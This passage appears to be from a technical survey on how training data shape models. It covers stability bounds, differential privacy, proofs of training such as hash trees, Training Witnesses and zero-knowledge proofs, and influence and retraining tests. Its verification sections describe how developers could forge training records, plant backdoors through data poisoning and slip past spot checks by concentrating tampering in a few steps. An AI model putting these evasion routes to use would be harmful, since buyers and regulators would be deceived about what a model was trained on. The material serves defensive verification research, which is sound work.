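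A small value also limits overfitting. If replacing an example hardly changes the model's loss on that example, the model cannot do much better on its training examples than on new ones.

Hardt and colleagues calculate a limit for gradient descent that uses one randomly chosen example per step. It holds under three conditions:

- The loss is convex.
- The loss is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that moving the weights by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance.
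- The loss is smooth with constant β, meaning that the same move changes the gradient by at most β times the distance, and no step size (learning rate) is larger than 2/β.

With n training examples and step sizes α₁ to α_T, the limit is

uniform stability ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

The proof follows the two training runs side by side. They start from the same weights and pick the same position in the dataset at each step:

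1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use an example that the datasets share. Because the loss is convex and the steps are small, the two sets of weights do not move further apart.
2. With probability 1/n, the runs use the example that differs. Each run then moves its weights by at most αL, so the gap grows by at most 2αL.
3. The average growth per step is therefore at most 2αL/n. Adding up the steps limits the final gap, and multiplying by L converts it into a difference in loss.

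With L = 1, 50,000 examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the step sizes add up to 100 and the limit is 2/50,000 × 100 = 0.004. If β is at most 200, replacing any one example changes the expected loss on any input by at most 0.004. Twice as much data would halve the limit, and twice as many steps would double it.

The taxi model does not qualify because the slope of the squared error has no upper limit, so an attacker who can enter any fare can move the model's quotes as far as they like.

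### Why the limit is weak for deep networks

Deep networks have non-convex losses, so even a step on a shared example can widen the gap between the two runs. Each step may multiply the gap by up to 1 + αβ. With α = 0.01 and β = 10, the factor is 1.1, so 100 steps could multiply the gap by almost 14,000.

Hardt and colleagues still obtain a limit for losses between 0 and 1, if the step size at step t is at most c/t for some constant c. The runs stay identical until they reach the example that differs, and by then the steps are usually small. The limit is

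(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc + 1)) × T^(βc/(βc + 1)).

With L = 1, c = 1, β = 100, 50,000 examples and 500,000 steps, the bound is about 8.9. Two losses between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is useless here.

*Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (Katende, 2025) proves that many networks also fail the smoothness condition, because they use ReLU, an operation that sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose the taxi model applied ReLU to its quotes. For the 1 km ride at $3, a weight of 0.001 gives a gradient of about −6, while a weight of −0.001 gives 0. The gradient jumps by about 6 between a positive and a negative weight, however close together they are, so no finite β is large enough. Katende adds that such networks may still be stable, but the usual proof does not apply to them.

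Experiments suggest that real networks are much more stable than the theory guarantees. On three image networks and a language model, Hardt and colleagues replaced one random training example, retrained with the same seed and measured the distance between the two sets of weights. The distance grew less than proportionally to the number of training steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and they call their theoretical limits pessimistic. The weights could drift apart much faster when the replaced example came at the start of training. These results cover only the replacements they tried, and an attacker would look for one that changes the weights more.

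Even the limit for convex losses assumes exact arithmetic. In *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, Shin and Park (2026) study training that rounds every update to a multiple of a fixed amount. They show that worst-case stability no longer improves with more data when each step uses the whole dataset.

A stability proof over exact numbers does not automatically hold for the program that runs, because the program rounds. For example, say each of 50,000 examples adds either 0.01 or nothing to a weight's update, and the program averages these contributions and rounds the result to a multiple of 0.01. If 25,000 examples contribute, the average is 0.005, a tie that the program rounds down to 0. If one more example contributes, the average is slightly larger and rounds up to 0.01. After 10,000 steps, the weights from these two runs differ by 100,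 whereas with exact arithmetic they would differ by 0.002. Real number formats round much more finely than this, and training on one random example at a time still limits the effect of a single example, with a limit that shrinks as the dataset grows.

### Differential privacy

Instead of proving that an existing algorithm is stable, a developer can add noise to training so that no single record can have much influence. Differential privacy is the standard way to define this. Sosnin and colleagues state it for a randomised procedure M. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

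P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) is in S) + δ.

A small ε means that one record hardly changes the probability of any result, and δ allows for a small probability of failure. The inequality is meant to prevent anyone from learning much about one person from the model, but it also limits what someone can achieve by planting one record.

The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes gradient descent by shrinking any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed size and adding random noise to the total. In the taxi model, the mistyped $16 fare produces a gradient of −56 at the first step. With a limit of 20, it counts as −20, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the training data included the ride. Because DP-SGD limits each gradient, its privacy guarantee doesn't require a convex or smooth loss, so it applies to deep networks.

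For k changed records, the inequality applies once for each replacement, so if δ is zero, the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to e^(kε). Suppose that training on honest data has a one in a million chance of producing a model with a certain backdoor. At ε = 1, one planted record can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. Ten records can raise it by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to 2.2%. With 14 records the calculated limit is above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance. The allowance for failure also grows, so a δ of 0.00001 for one record becomes about 0.13 for ten.

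To limit the factor for ten records to e, or about 2.7, a developer needs ε = 0.1 for each record, which requires much more noise. The noise must also stay secret. Publishing the seed would let others repeat the run exactly, but it would remove the randomness that the privacy guarantee depends on.

The guarantee reduces accuracy. VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion weights that Google released in September 2025, was one of the largest models trained privately from the start at that time. Google used an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and reported that the model performed about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The loss of accuracy may also be uneven, since Sosnin and colleagues warn that private training can introduce discriminatory effects.

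## Proving which data and procedure produced a model

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model usually receives a file of weights and a statement about how the developer trained it, and a regulator may receive no more. Nothing visible in the weights links them to a dataset, so a dishonest developer could show the buyer one dataset and train on another. Where laws require developers to describe their training data, someone still has to check that the description is true.

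Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant some backdoors that no feasible examination of the finished model would find. A buyer therefore needs evidence about the training itself. Such evidence, called a proof of training, should let an outsider check that the stated data and procedure produced the model, ideally using a small fraction of the computation needed to train it again.

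### Commitments and hash trees

A proof of training must first fix the data, so that the developer cannot swap them afterwards. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A developer who publishes the hash of a dataset has therefore committed to that dataset. The hash does not reveal the data unless someone can guess them. Some data, such as taxi fares, are easy to guess, so a careful developer would add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

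With a single hash, an outsider needs the whole dataset to check one record. A hash tree avoids this. For four taxi rides A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each ride, then hashes the results in pairs to get one hash for A and B and another for C and D. Hashing those two together gives the root, which the developer publishes. To prove that ride C is in the dataset, the developer reveals C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The outsider recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. In a dataset of a million rides, proving that one ride is included takes only 20 such hashes.

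Berghoff (2020) applied hash trees to training in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. The developer puts the starting weights, the training algorithm, the hashes of the examples and the order of their use into one tree and signs the root. An inspector who later receives this material can check it against the root, train the network again and see whether the same weights come out. If they do, the developer cannot have lied about the data or the method. But the inspector needs as much computing power as the final training run took, and sees all the data.

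### Replaying part of the training

Berghoff also proposes a version that needs less computation, which divides the training run into intervals. The developer saves a checkpoint of the weights at the end of each interval and includes all the checkpoints in the tree. After the developer signs the root, the inspector replays only a random sample of the intervals, so the developer has to disclose only the examples used in them.

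Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, works in much the same way. It was first meant to settle who owns a model, because only the real owner should have a plausible series of checkpoints leading to it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how the inspector allows for small differences, since the same training steps rarely give exactly the same weights on different hardware. The test divides the gap between the replayed and the claimed checkpoint by the average distance the weights moved in the two versions, and the inspector accepts any error below a chosen limit. If the taxi model's weight went from 1 to 2 according to the developer and from 1 to 1.98 in the replay, the error is about 2%.

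Researchers later found several ways to forge such records. The simplest is to claim that training began at the finished weights, or very close to them. A forger can also invent training examples whose gradients push the weights in a chosen direction, or hide small deviations within the permitted error. Berghoff had pointed out that a developer can also understate the number of steps in an interval and use the undeclared ones to add a large amount of poisoned data. Only replaying that interval would expose this.

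Proof-of-learning also assumes that a forger wants to spend less on computing than the original training run cost. A company that wants to hide its real data from a regulator may be willing to spend more.

### Traces of recent training data

Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they call proof of training data. The record should convince an inspector that a particular dataset, and no other, produced the model, however many resources the developer puts into forgery. To prevent the developer from inventing starting weights or examples, the developer must commit in advance to a random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

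Choi and colleagues' other main tool is a test for made-up checkpoints that takes little enough compute to run on every interval. It relies on their finding that language models briefly overfit to the examples they have just trained on. To measure this, the inspector subtracts the model's loss on one training example from its average loss on validation examples, which it never trained on. The difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, then slowly shrinks. They observed the effect in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, where it was clearer in the version with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million.

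The inspector can also use the size of the jump to put an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer left out. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so about 10% of them should have jumps below the validation set's 10th percentile. Few of the examples used in training should fall that low. Suppose 4% of the claimed examples do. Even if all of these were skipped, the skipped share would be at most about 4/10, or 40%. The inspector needs only a small sample of the data for this, and the methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

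The test checks for signs of the declared training data, so it reveals little about any undeclared data. Choi and colleagues also state that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. They do not prove that the test is secure, and the inspector needs access to the training data and weights.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

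Replaying a random selection of steps gives a guarantee that is easy to calculate. If an inspector replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a false step, then k false steps all escape with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ.

An inspector who replays 1% of the training steps (p = 1%) has about a 5% chance of missing all of 300 false steps, a 37% chance of missing all of 100, and a 99% chance of missing a single one. To catch a single false step with 95% probability, the inspector would have to replay 95% of the training run.

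Spot checks are therefore good at exposing a developer who skipped much of the work or trained on a very different dataset, but they often miss a small change. In Berghoff's example, an inspector replays 50 of a run's 2,500 intervals, and an attacker who falsifies five escapes about 90% of the time. Berghoff added that so few intervals might not hold enough poisoned data for the attack to work. That argument weakened in 2025, when Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned texts needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. One training step of a large model processes many texts, so an attacker might fit all the poisoned ones into a few steps.

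### Training Witnesses

The most developed system of this kind is Witnesses. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, designed it to record every training step while replaying only about 1% of them. A recording program runs on the developer's own machines and does the following at each step:

1. It records a short summary, or sketch, of the current weights, a hash of the optimiser's internal state, and hashes of the batch of data.
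2. After the update, it records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new optimiser state.
3. It computes a random number from everything recorded so far, which decides whether to replay the step. By then the developer has committed to the result, and so cannot cheat only on the steps that escape.
4. If the number selects the step, the program repeats the declared update from the same starting point. It compares the sketch, the complete optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight.
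5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or alter a record without breaking the chain.

A verifier then checks the chain, confirms that each step begins where the last one ended, and compares the released model with the record of the final weights. None of this requires retraining the model. The verifier can also confirm that the developer used the same update program at every step, without learning what the program was.

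Saving every weight at every step would be far too slow, so the program records a sketch of the weights by multiplying each row by a few fixed random directions. Suppose a row has two weights, 3 and 5, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The sketch is 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8. Changing only the first weight to 4 gives 6.4, which exposes the change. To keep the sketch at 5.8, a cheater has to change both weights, for example to 7 and 2. In general, a sketch with l directions can miss a change only if the change alters at least l + 1 weights in the row. This makes a hidden change easier to find by checking one weight at random.

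That random check is still weak by itself. If a change is invisible to the sketch and alters one weight in a thousand, a 1% replay rate exposes it with a probability of only 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 per false step. Comparing optimiser states raises the chance to about 1% per false step, because training on undeclared data normally changes the optimiser state too, and the replay compares all of it.

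For each batch of training data, the program makes one hash that fixes the batch as a whole and others that cover every run of a certain number of tokens. A verifier can later use the second kind to check whether a particular text was in the training data. To compute the hashes of these runs quickly, the program treats tokens like the digits of a number. In the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, the first run of three gives 314. To get the next run, the program drops the 3, shifts the other digits and adds the 1, which gives 141. A developer can use these hashes to show that a benchmark's questions were absent from the training data. Like the overlap checks on a dataset, this works only for exact wording.

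In tests with 1% of steps replayed, Witnesses detected replaced, added and removed data almost every time, at the levels of tampering that earlier research associates with effective poisoning. Choi and colleagues' method did not reliably detect added data. But Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the run, which is the pattern that random replays catch most easily. An attacker who concentrated it in a few steps would be caught less often, as the arithmetic above implies. Liu and Sharma also let an attacker who knew the sketch's directions try to optimise a model with 100 million weights to change its outputs while keeping the sketch the same. The sketch exposed every reported attempt.

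The overhead is low for a method that records every step. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest, split across two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

The recording program runs on a computer that the developer controls, so its secret keys need protection. Anyone who obtained them could sign a false record of any training run. Liu and Sharma hide the keys in an obfuscated program, and the verifier has to trust their assumption that the developer can neither extract its code nor imitate it. To test this, they gave a copy of the software to Kimi K3, a language model from Moonshot, and asked it to produce a valid but false record. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They do not present this as a full security audit, and a determined attacker could take much longer. A cryptographic proof could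 replace the obfuscated program, but it would be slower.

The verifier must count an abandoned run as a failure, or the developer could restart whenever a replay exposed a false step. The record covers only the training that begins from the starting weights, so if the developer fine-tunes a model that already contains a backdoor, a valid record of the fine-tuning will not reveal it.

### How zero-knowledge proofs work

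A zero-knowledge proof can confirm every training step without rerunning any of them or revealing the data. The developer commits to the data and weights, writes the training calculation as a large set of equations, and produces a short proof that the committed numbers satisfy all the equations. The verifier can check the proof in seconds or less. Someone who did not do the calculation correctly has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

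Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier confirm a long sum without adding it up. Take the function f(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1. When x and y are each 0 or 1, its four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the developer claims a total of 11.

1. The developer adds up the values over y and sends the result as a function of x, which is 7x + 2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 (2 and 9) add up to 11.
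2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The function gives 37.
3. The developer sends f(5, y) = 15y + 11. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 (11 and 26) add up to 37.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, which gives 71, and confirms from the committed data that f(5, 4) is 71.

A developer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at the random x. The developer then has to defend that wrong value in the next round, and the last step exposes the error. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Every entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of this kind, and most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. For other operations, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each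 pair of input and output appears in a public table.

Producing the proof takes the most computing resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says this is partly because the proofs use exact whole numbers, often about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for fast arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, this added up to about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, so the software had to process the layers one after another to fit the work on one GPU.

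### What the existing systems prove

The first systems for proving that training was done correctly handled small networks. zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, proves that the forward and backward passes of a training update are correct. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, also combines the proofs of successive updates into one, so the verifier does not have to check each one separately.

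Proofs of training became feasible for larger models when researchers turned to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training only small matrices added to its fixed original weights. *VeriLoRA*, by Liao, Wang and colleagues, proves one LoRA update at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, by Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), links the whole series of updates to a committed dataset. It proves that every training example came from that dataset and that the developer kept to stated limits, such as a maximum share of medical texts, without revealing which examples the developer chose.

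*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is named for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but it proves a finished model's score on test texts. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the texts, which stops the developer from tuning the model to the test or substituting a better one. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long training took. But the proof contains no information about the training data, and a model with a backdoor could earn a good score.

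| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | each training update | 10 million | under 1 second per update |
| Kaizen | a series of updates | 10 million | about 15 minutes per update |
| VeriLoRA | one LoRA update on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | all LoRA updates and the choice of data | not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per update |
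| zkLLMPoT | the finished model's score on chosen texts | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds per audit |

The times come from different hardware and settings, so they show only the rough scale. The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, not timings of a complete proof. The Verifiable Fine-Tuning figures are hard to judge without knowing the model's size.

Even so, the proving time adds up over a training run. At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 updates of its small image network would take about 102 days. With VeriLoRA, proving 10,000 updates of the smallest model would take 14 days, with only one example per update. Liao and colleagues describe VeriLoRA as about a thousand times slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but their own times for the smallest model, 122 seconds with the proof and 0.89 seconds without, give a factor of about 140. Verification took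 less than four seconds even for the largest models.

### A design for frontier models

These systems are far from covering the training of a leading language model, which involves hundreds of billions of weights and thousands of GPUs. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design for training runs of this size in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They object that existing proofs check a whole-number approximation of training instead of the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs performed. They also cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

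Their design avoids most of that computation because the developer proves only what an auditor asks about. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the architecture. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step. The auditor can then challenge a step. The developer reruns it from saved weights and proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the hashes and follow the committed description.

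A developer might still make up a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place. To prevent this, the auditor installs devices on the cables between the computers to independently hash the data passing through. The devices cannot monitor traffic between GPUs inside the same computer.

For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, the estimated overhead is 2% to 10% of the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of this comes from making the GPUs' arithmetic exactly repeatable. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. Each copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so storing a copy from each of the last 100 steps requires about 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre.

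Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The design so far covers only the first stage of training, and only for models that use all their weights for every token. This excludes reinforcement learning and models that activate a few of their parts at a time, both of which the proposal describes as increasingly important for leading models. Because the auditor challenges only some of the steps, a small deviation could go undetected here too.

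### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner cannot easily read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside. If that program hashes the data, trains the model and signs the result, an outsider can verify the run without repeating any of the training. The obfuscated program in *Training Witnesses* serves a similar purpose without special hardware.

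This approach is fast, but Xia and colleagues note that the outsider must trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside the protected area. Attackers have also extracted secrets from such chips, for instance by measuring how they behave while they calculate. A chip company's reputation may be enough for a hospital, but probably not for governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty, since only a handful of companies make these chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect designing, certifying and installing new chips for this purpose to take six to ten years.

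Hardware and proofs can also be combined. Akgül and colleagues suggest using a protected area to confirm that nobody has modified the software that selects the data, and a zero-knowledge proof to confirm the arithmetic.

### Optimistic checking

Optimistic systems accept a training run unless a spot check finds a fault, and rely on penalties to discourage cheating. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a customer pays an outside company to fine-tune a model. The company puts down a deposit, trains the model, and posts commitments to its checkpoints on a blockchain, where it cannot change them. A committee then replays randomly chosen intervals of the training run. If a majority of the committee finds a fault, the company loses money.

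The committee's GPUs may differ from the company's, so their results may not match exactly. To measure how much difference is normal, the customer first runs the same training on several kinds of GPU and compares the gradients. The committee rejects an interval only if its gradients differ by more than this. In tests with fixed settings, the committee wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results and caught every case of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and altered inputs that Su and colleagues tried. They also designed an attack that tried to change particular predictions while staying within the permitted difference. The attack never succeeded against OVIG, but it succeeded against both proof-of-learning and the method of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting.

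The checks added 14.3% to the computation. The company needed to save a checkpoint only once every 2,000 steps, which reduced storage by a factor of almost 2,000.

Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose a company would gain $1 million by cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught. On average, cheating stops being profitable once the penalty exceeds $9 million, because 10% of $9 million equals 90% of $1 million. Such a penalty works against a company that wants to save on computing, but it may not deter an intelligence agency that wants a backdoor in a hospital's software, since the backdoor could be worth more than any deposit. Su and colleagues assume that participants act to maximise their income and that most committee members are honest. The committee may also need to see the training data, which would rule the method out for many medical records.

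### What a valid proof leaves open

A taxi company that trained its model on the mistyped $16 fare could supply a valid proof of training, and the model would still overcharge. Berghoff makes the same point about data poisoning, noting that the hash tree shows that the developer used the stated data, but someone still has to check those data for manipulation.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for programs that collect data from the web. A cryptographic system can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. A training record likewise covers only what happened after the commitment.

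A proof of training makes a dataset worth inspecting, because the findings then apply to a known model. Zero-knowledge proofs complicate inspection by keeping the data secret. A buyer might learn that at most 5% of the examples carried the tag "medical", but would have to trust whoever assigned the tags. One solution is to let an independent auditor inspect the data in confidence and publish the findings with the dataset's hash, so the buyer can match them to the proof.

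A proof also shows only that D produced M(D), not what model a slightly different dataset would have produced. The taxi company could train once with the correct fare and once with the mistyped one and obtain a valid proof for each run, even though the two models would output very different prices.

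## Testing whether outputs depend on particular training data

The taxi company can find out how much the mistyped $16 fare matters by training its model once with the error and once without it, then comparing the quotes. The same test works for any model that the tester has the resources to retrain. It requires no theory of how the network learns, because it measures the effect directly.

The tester first chooses how to alter the data. Removing examples tests whether an output depends on them. Changing labels simulates annotators' mistakes, and adding noise to the inputs simulates poor measurements. Resampling simulates collecting the whole dataset again. To resample, the tester draws examples at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some examples then appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.

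After training a model on the altered data, the tester gives both models the same test inputs and counts how often their answers differ. Researchers call the share of answers that differ "churn."

Models with almost the same accuracy can have high churn, meaning that they disagree on many individual predictions. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) tested small networks that predict properties of molecules and materials. They resampled each of nine datasets ten times, trained a network on each sample and compared all 45 pairs for each dataset. On average, the accuracy of two networks differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. A laboratory that uses such a model to decide which molecules to make would therefore have made quite different choices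 with an equally good dataset.

Scher and Trügler mention two older scores that measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when its training labels are noisy. Such scores miss changes that cancel out, because a model that gains as many right answers as it loses keeps the same accuracy.

### Why the test needs a baseline

Two networks trained on the same data make some different predictions if their random seeds differ. Suppose new seeds alone change 3% of a model's predictions, and removing 1% of the data and retraining changes 5%. Only the remaining 2 percentage points can be attributed to the data. A tester who hadn't measured the effect of the seeds would attribute all 5% to the data. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) applied the same reasoning to new versions of a model, whose predictions should differ at least as much as those of two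 retrains of an unchanged model.

The baseline rate of disagreement between networks trained on the same data can be large. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained a network on the small photos of CIFAR-10. When each run used new starting weights and a new data order, two networks disagreed on 8.0% of the test photos, although each got about 92% right. Fixing only the starting weights reduced this to 5.7%, while fixing only the data order made almost no difference. With both fixed, networks trained on CPUs were identical, but those trained on GPUs still disagreed on 3.7%.

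Testers should measure the baseline on the same hardware they use for the test. Removing an example may shift every later example into a different batch, which has the same effect as reordering the data. To avoid this, testers can leave the example in place and multiply its loss by zero.

The choice of seed can affect outputs even more when inputs differ from the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained models that differed only in their seed to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models were similarly accurate on photographs from familiar cameras, but their accuracy varied much more on a type of camera absent from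 the training data. A baseline for variation between seeds, if measured on the usual test set, may therefore be far too low for the inputs the system receives in use.

A tester can separate the effect of the data from that of the random seeds in two ways. One is to train several models on each version of the data and compare the averages, which shows how the training procedure tends to respond to the change in data. The other is to fix everything except the data, which shows how one particular model would have turned out with different data.

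Prastalo and Jablonka's results suggest that the sample of training data mattered more than the seed in their small datasets. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample from different starting weights did not reliably reduce churn, but averaging networks trained on different samples reduced it by 40% to 54% on every dataset. Training two networks together on different samples, with a penalty for disagreeing, cut churn from 16.1% to 5.7% on a dataset about inhibitors of a human enzyme.

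Even one extra training run can show which predictions need attention. When Prastalo and Jablonka ranked the test cases by how much two models disagreed on them, the top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the predictions that changed class.

### Influence functions

Each retraining run measures the effect of one change to the training data. Removing each example in turn from a set of 50,000 takes 50,000 runs, and removing each possible pair takes about 1.25 billion. An influence function estimates these effects from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017.

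Let θ be the trained weights, N the number of training examples and L(z, θ) the loss on an example z. Removing z changes the weights by approximately

(1/N) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) measures how much the loss on example z changes with small changes to the weights. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves around the trained weights. The sharper the curve, the less a single example affects the weights. Multiplying the estimated change in the weights by the gradient of an output gives the estimated change in that output.

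Suppose the taxi company has 99 rides of 1 km at $3 each, and one 2 km ride whose fare was mistyped as $16. The trained weight is 3.194, so the predicted fare for 10 km is $31.94. The gradient for the mistyped ride is 2 × (6.388 − 16) × 2 = −38.45, and H is 2.06. The formula predicts that removing the ride will change the weight by −38.45/(100 × 2.06) = −0.187 and lower the predicted fare to $30.08. Retraining without the ride gives $30.00.

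The estimate is good because removing one ride in a hundred is a small change. If the data held only the mistyped ride and one correct ride, the formula would predict that removing the mistyped ride lowers the weight from 7 to 6.2, but the weight would actually fall to 3.

The derivation also assumes that the loss has second derivatives, that it is strongly convex (it curves upwards in every direction, so there is only one minimum), and that training has reached this minimum. Deep networks generally violate the last two conditions. Their Hessians are also far too large to compute in full, so methods for deep networks have to approximate them, for example by estimating the curvature during training. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) built an optimiser that does this with almost the usual amount of computation, and used it to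 train a language model with 773 million weights. The optimiser can also estimate how sensitive a model is to its training examples.

### The smallest removal that changes a prediction

Influence estimates can guide a search for the few examples on which a prediction depends. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip a classifier's answer:

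1. Estimate how much the removal of each training text would change the predicted probability.
2. Sort the texts so that those pushing hardest towards the current answer come first.
3. Add up the estimates from the top of the list until the total is large enough to flip the answer.
4. Adjust the weights as if these texts were gone, and look for a smaller set among them. Repeat until no smaller set turns up.

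They then retrained the classifier without the chosen texts to see whether the answer actually flipped. All the classifiers were logistic regressions, which are simple convex models for which influence estimates work well. Some used word counts and others used features from BERT, an older language model.

The search found a set for almost 80% of the film reviews in the test data. The sets contained an average of 151 texts when the classifier used word counts and 303 when it used BERT features, though a few dozen were enough for many reviews. The search succeeded for only about 10% of student essays, which the classifier sorted into top grades and the rest. This does not prove that the predictions for the other 90% are robust, because the search may have missed sets that would have worked. One possible reason for the difference is that nine out of ten essays had the same label, so a large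 amount of training data supported most predictions.

The retraining step was necessary. On tweets with BERT features, the search returned a set for 90% of the test cases, but removing the set flipped the answer in only 68% of all test cases, so about a quarter of the proposed sets failed to flip it.

Sometimes removing one training text was enough to change a prediction. The classifier had wrongly labelled a favourable film review as negative, and removing a single negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs would have corrected the error. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such findings to contest automated decisions. For example, a student with a poor grade might argue that the few training essays responsible for it were mislabelled or irrelevant. The model's confidence cannot replace this test, because some confident predictions also depended on only a few examples.

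Broderick, Giordano and Meager had proposed a very similar algorithm in 2020 to test conclusions in economics. They found that removing less than 1% of the data could overturn the results of several influential papers. In 2025, Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick applied the approach to public rankings of language models, which are based on people's votes between pairs of answers. On one popular platform, dropping well under 0.1% of the votes changed which model came first. Standard errors would not have revealed this sensitivity, because they measure random variation between samples, not the effect of the few most influential data points.

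### Datamodels

Another approach is to learn the effects from a large number of real training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 training photos. For every test photo, they recorded each network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the network got the photo wrong. They then fitted a linear formula for each test photo:

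predicted margin = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀₀s₅₀₀₀₀.

Here sᵢ is 1 if training photo i was in the random half and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the photo's estimated effect. This is ordinary linear regression, except that each data point is a complete training run. The fit includes a penalty that sets many of the wᵢ to zero, because most training photos should have little effect on the output for a given test photo.

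Suppose the datamodel predicts a margin of 2.0 for a photo of a cat when the training set is complete, and the 200 largest effects of individual training photos add up to 2.1. The datamodel then predicts that removing those 200 photos will lower the margin to −0.1, so networks trained without them should typically misclassify the cat.

Ilyas and colleagues checked their predictions in two ways. On new random halves of the data, the predicted margins had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the average margins of 100 retrained networks. The second check was more demanding because the datamodels had learned only from random halves, and now the researchers removed particular groups of 10 to 1,280 photos, such as those most similar to the test photo. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.96, and a similar test on satellite images gave 0.90.

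They then used the datamodels to look for fragile predictions. For half of the CIFAR-10 test photos, they could flip the prediction by changing the labels of 35 training photos (0.07% of the training data), chosen separately for each test photo.

Making a model misclassify a test photo takes more training photos if they are removed than if they are mislabeled, because removal only takes away evidence for the right answer, while a false label adds evidence for a wrong one. For about half of a sample of 300 test photos, removing 250 or fewer chosen training photos was enough to make the model's answer wrong (the paper's introduction gives the figure as fewer than 200). For a fifth of the sample, removing fewer than 40 was enough.

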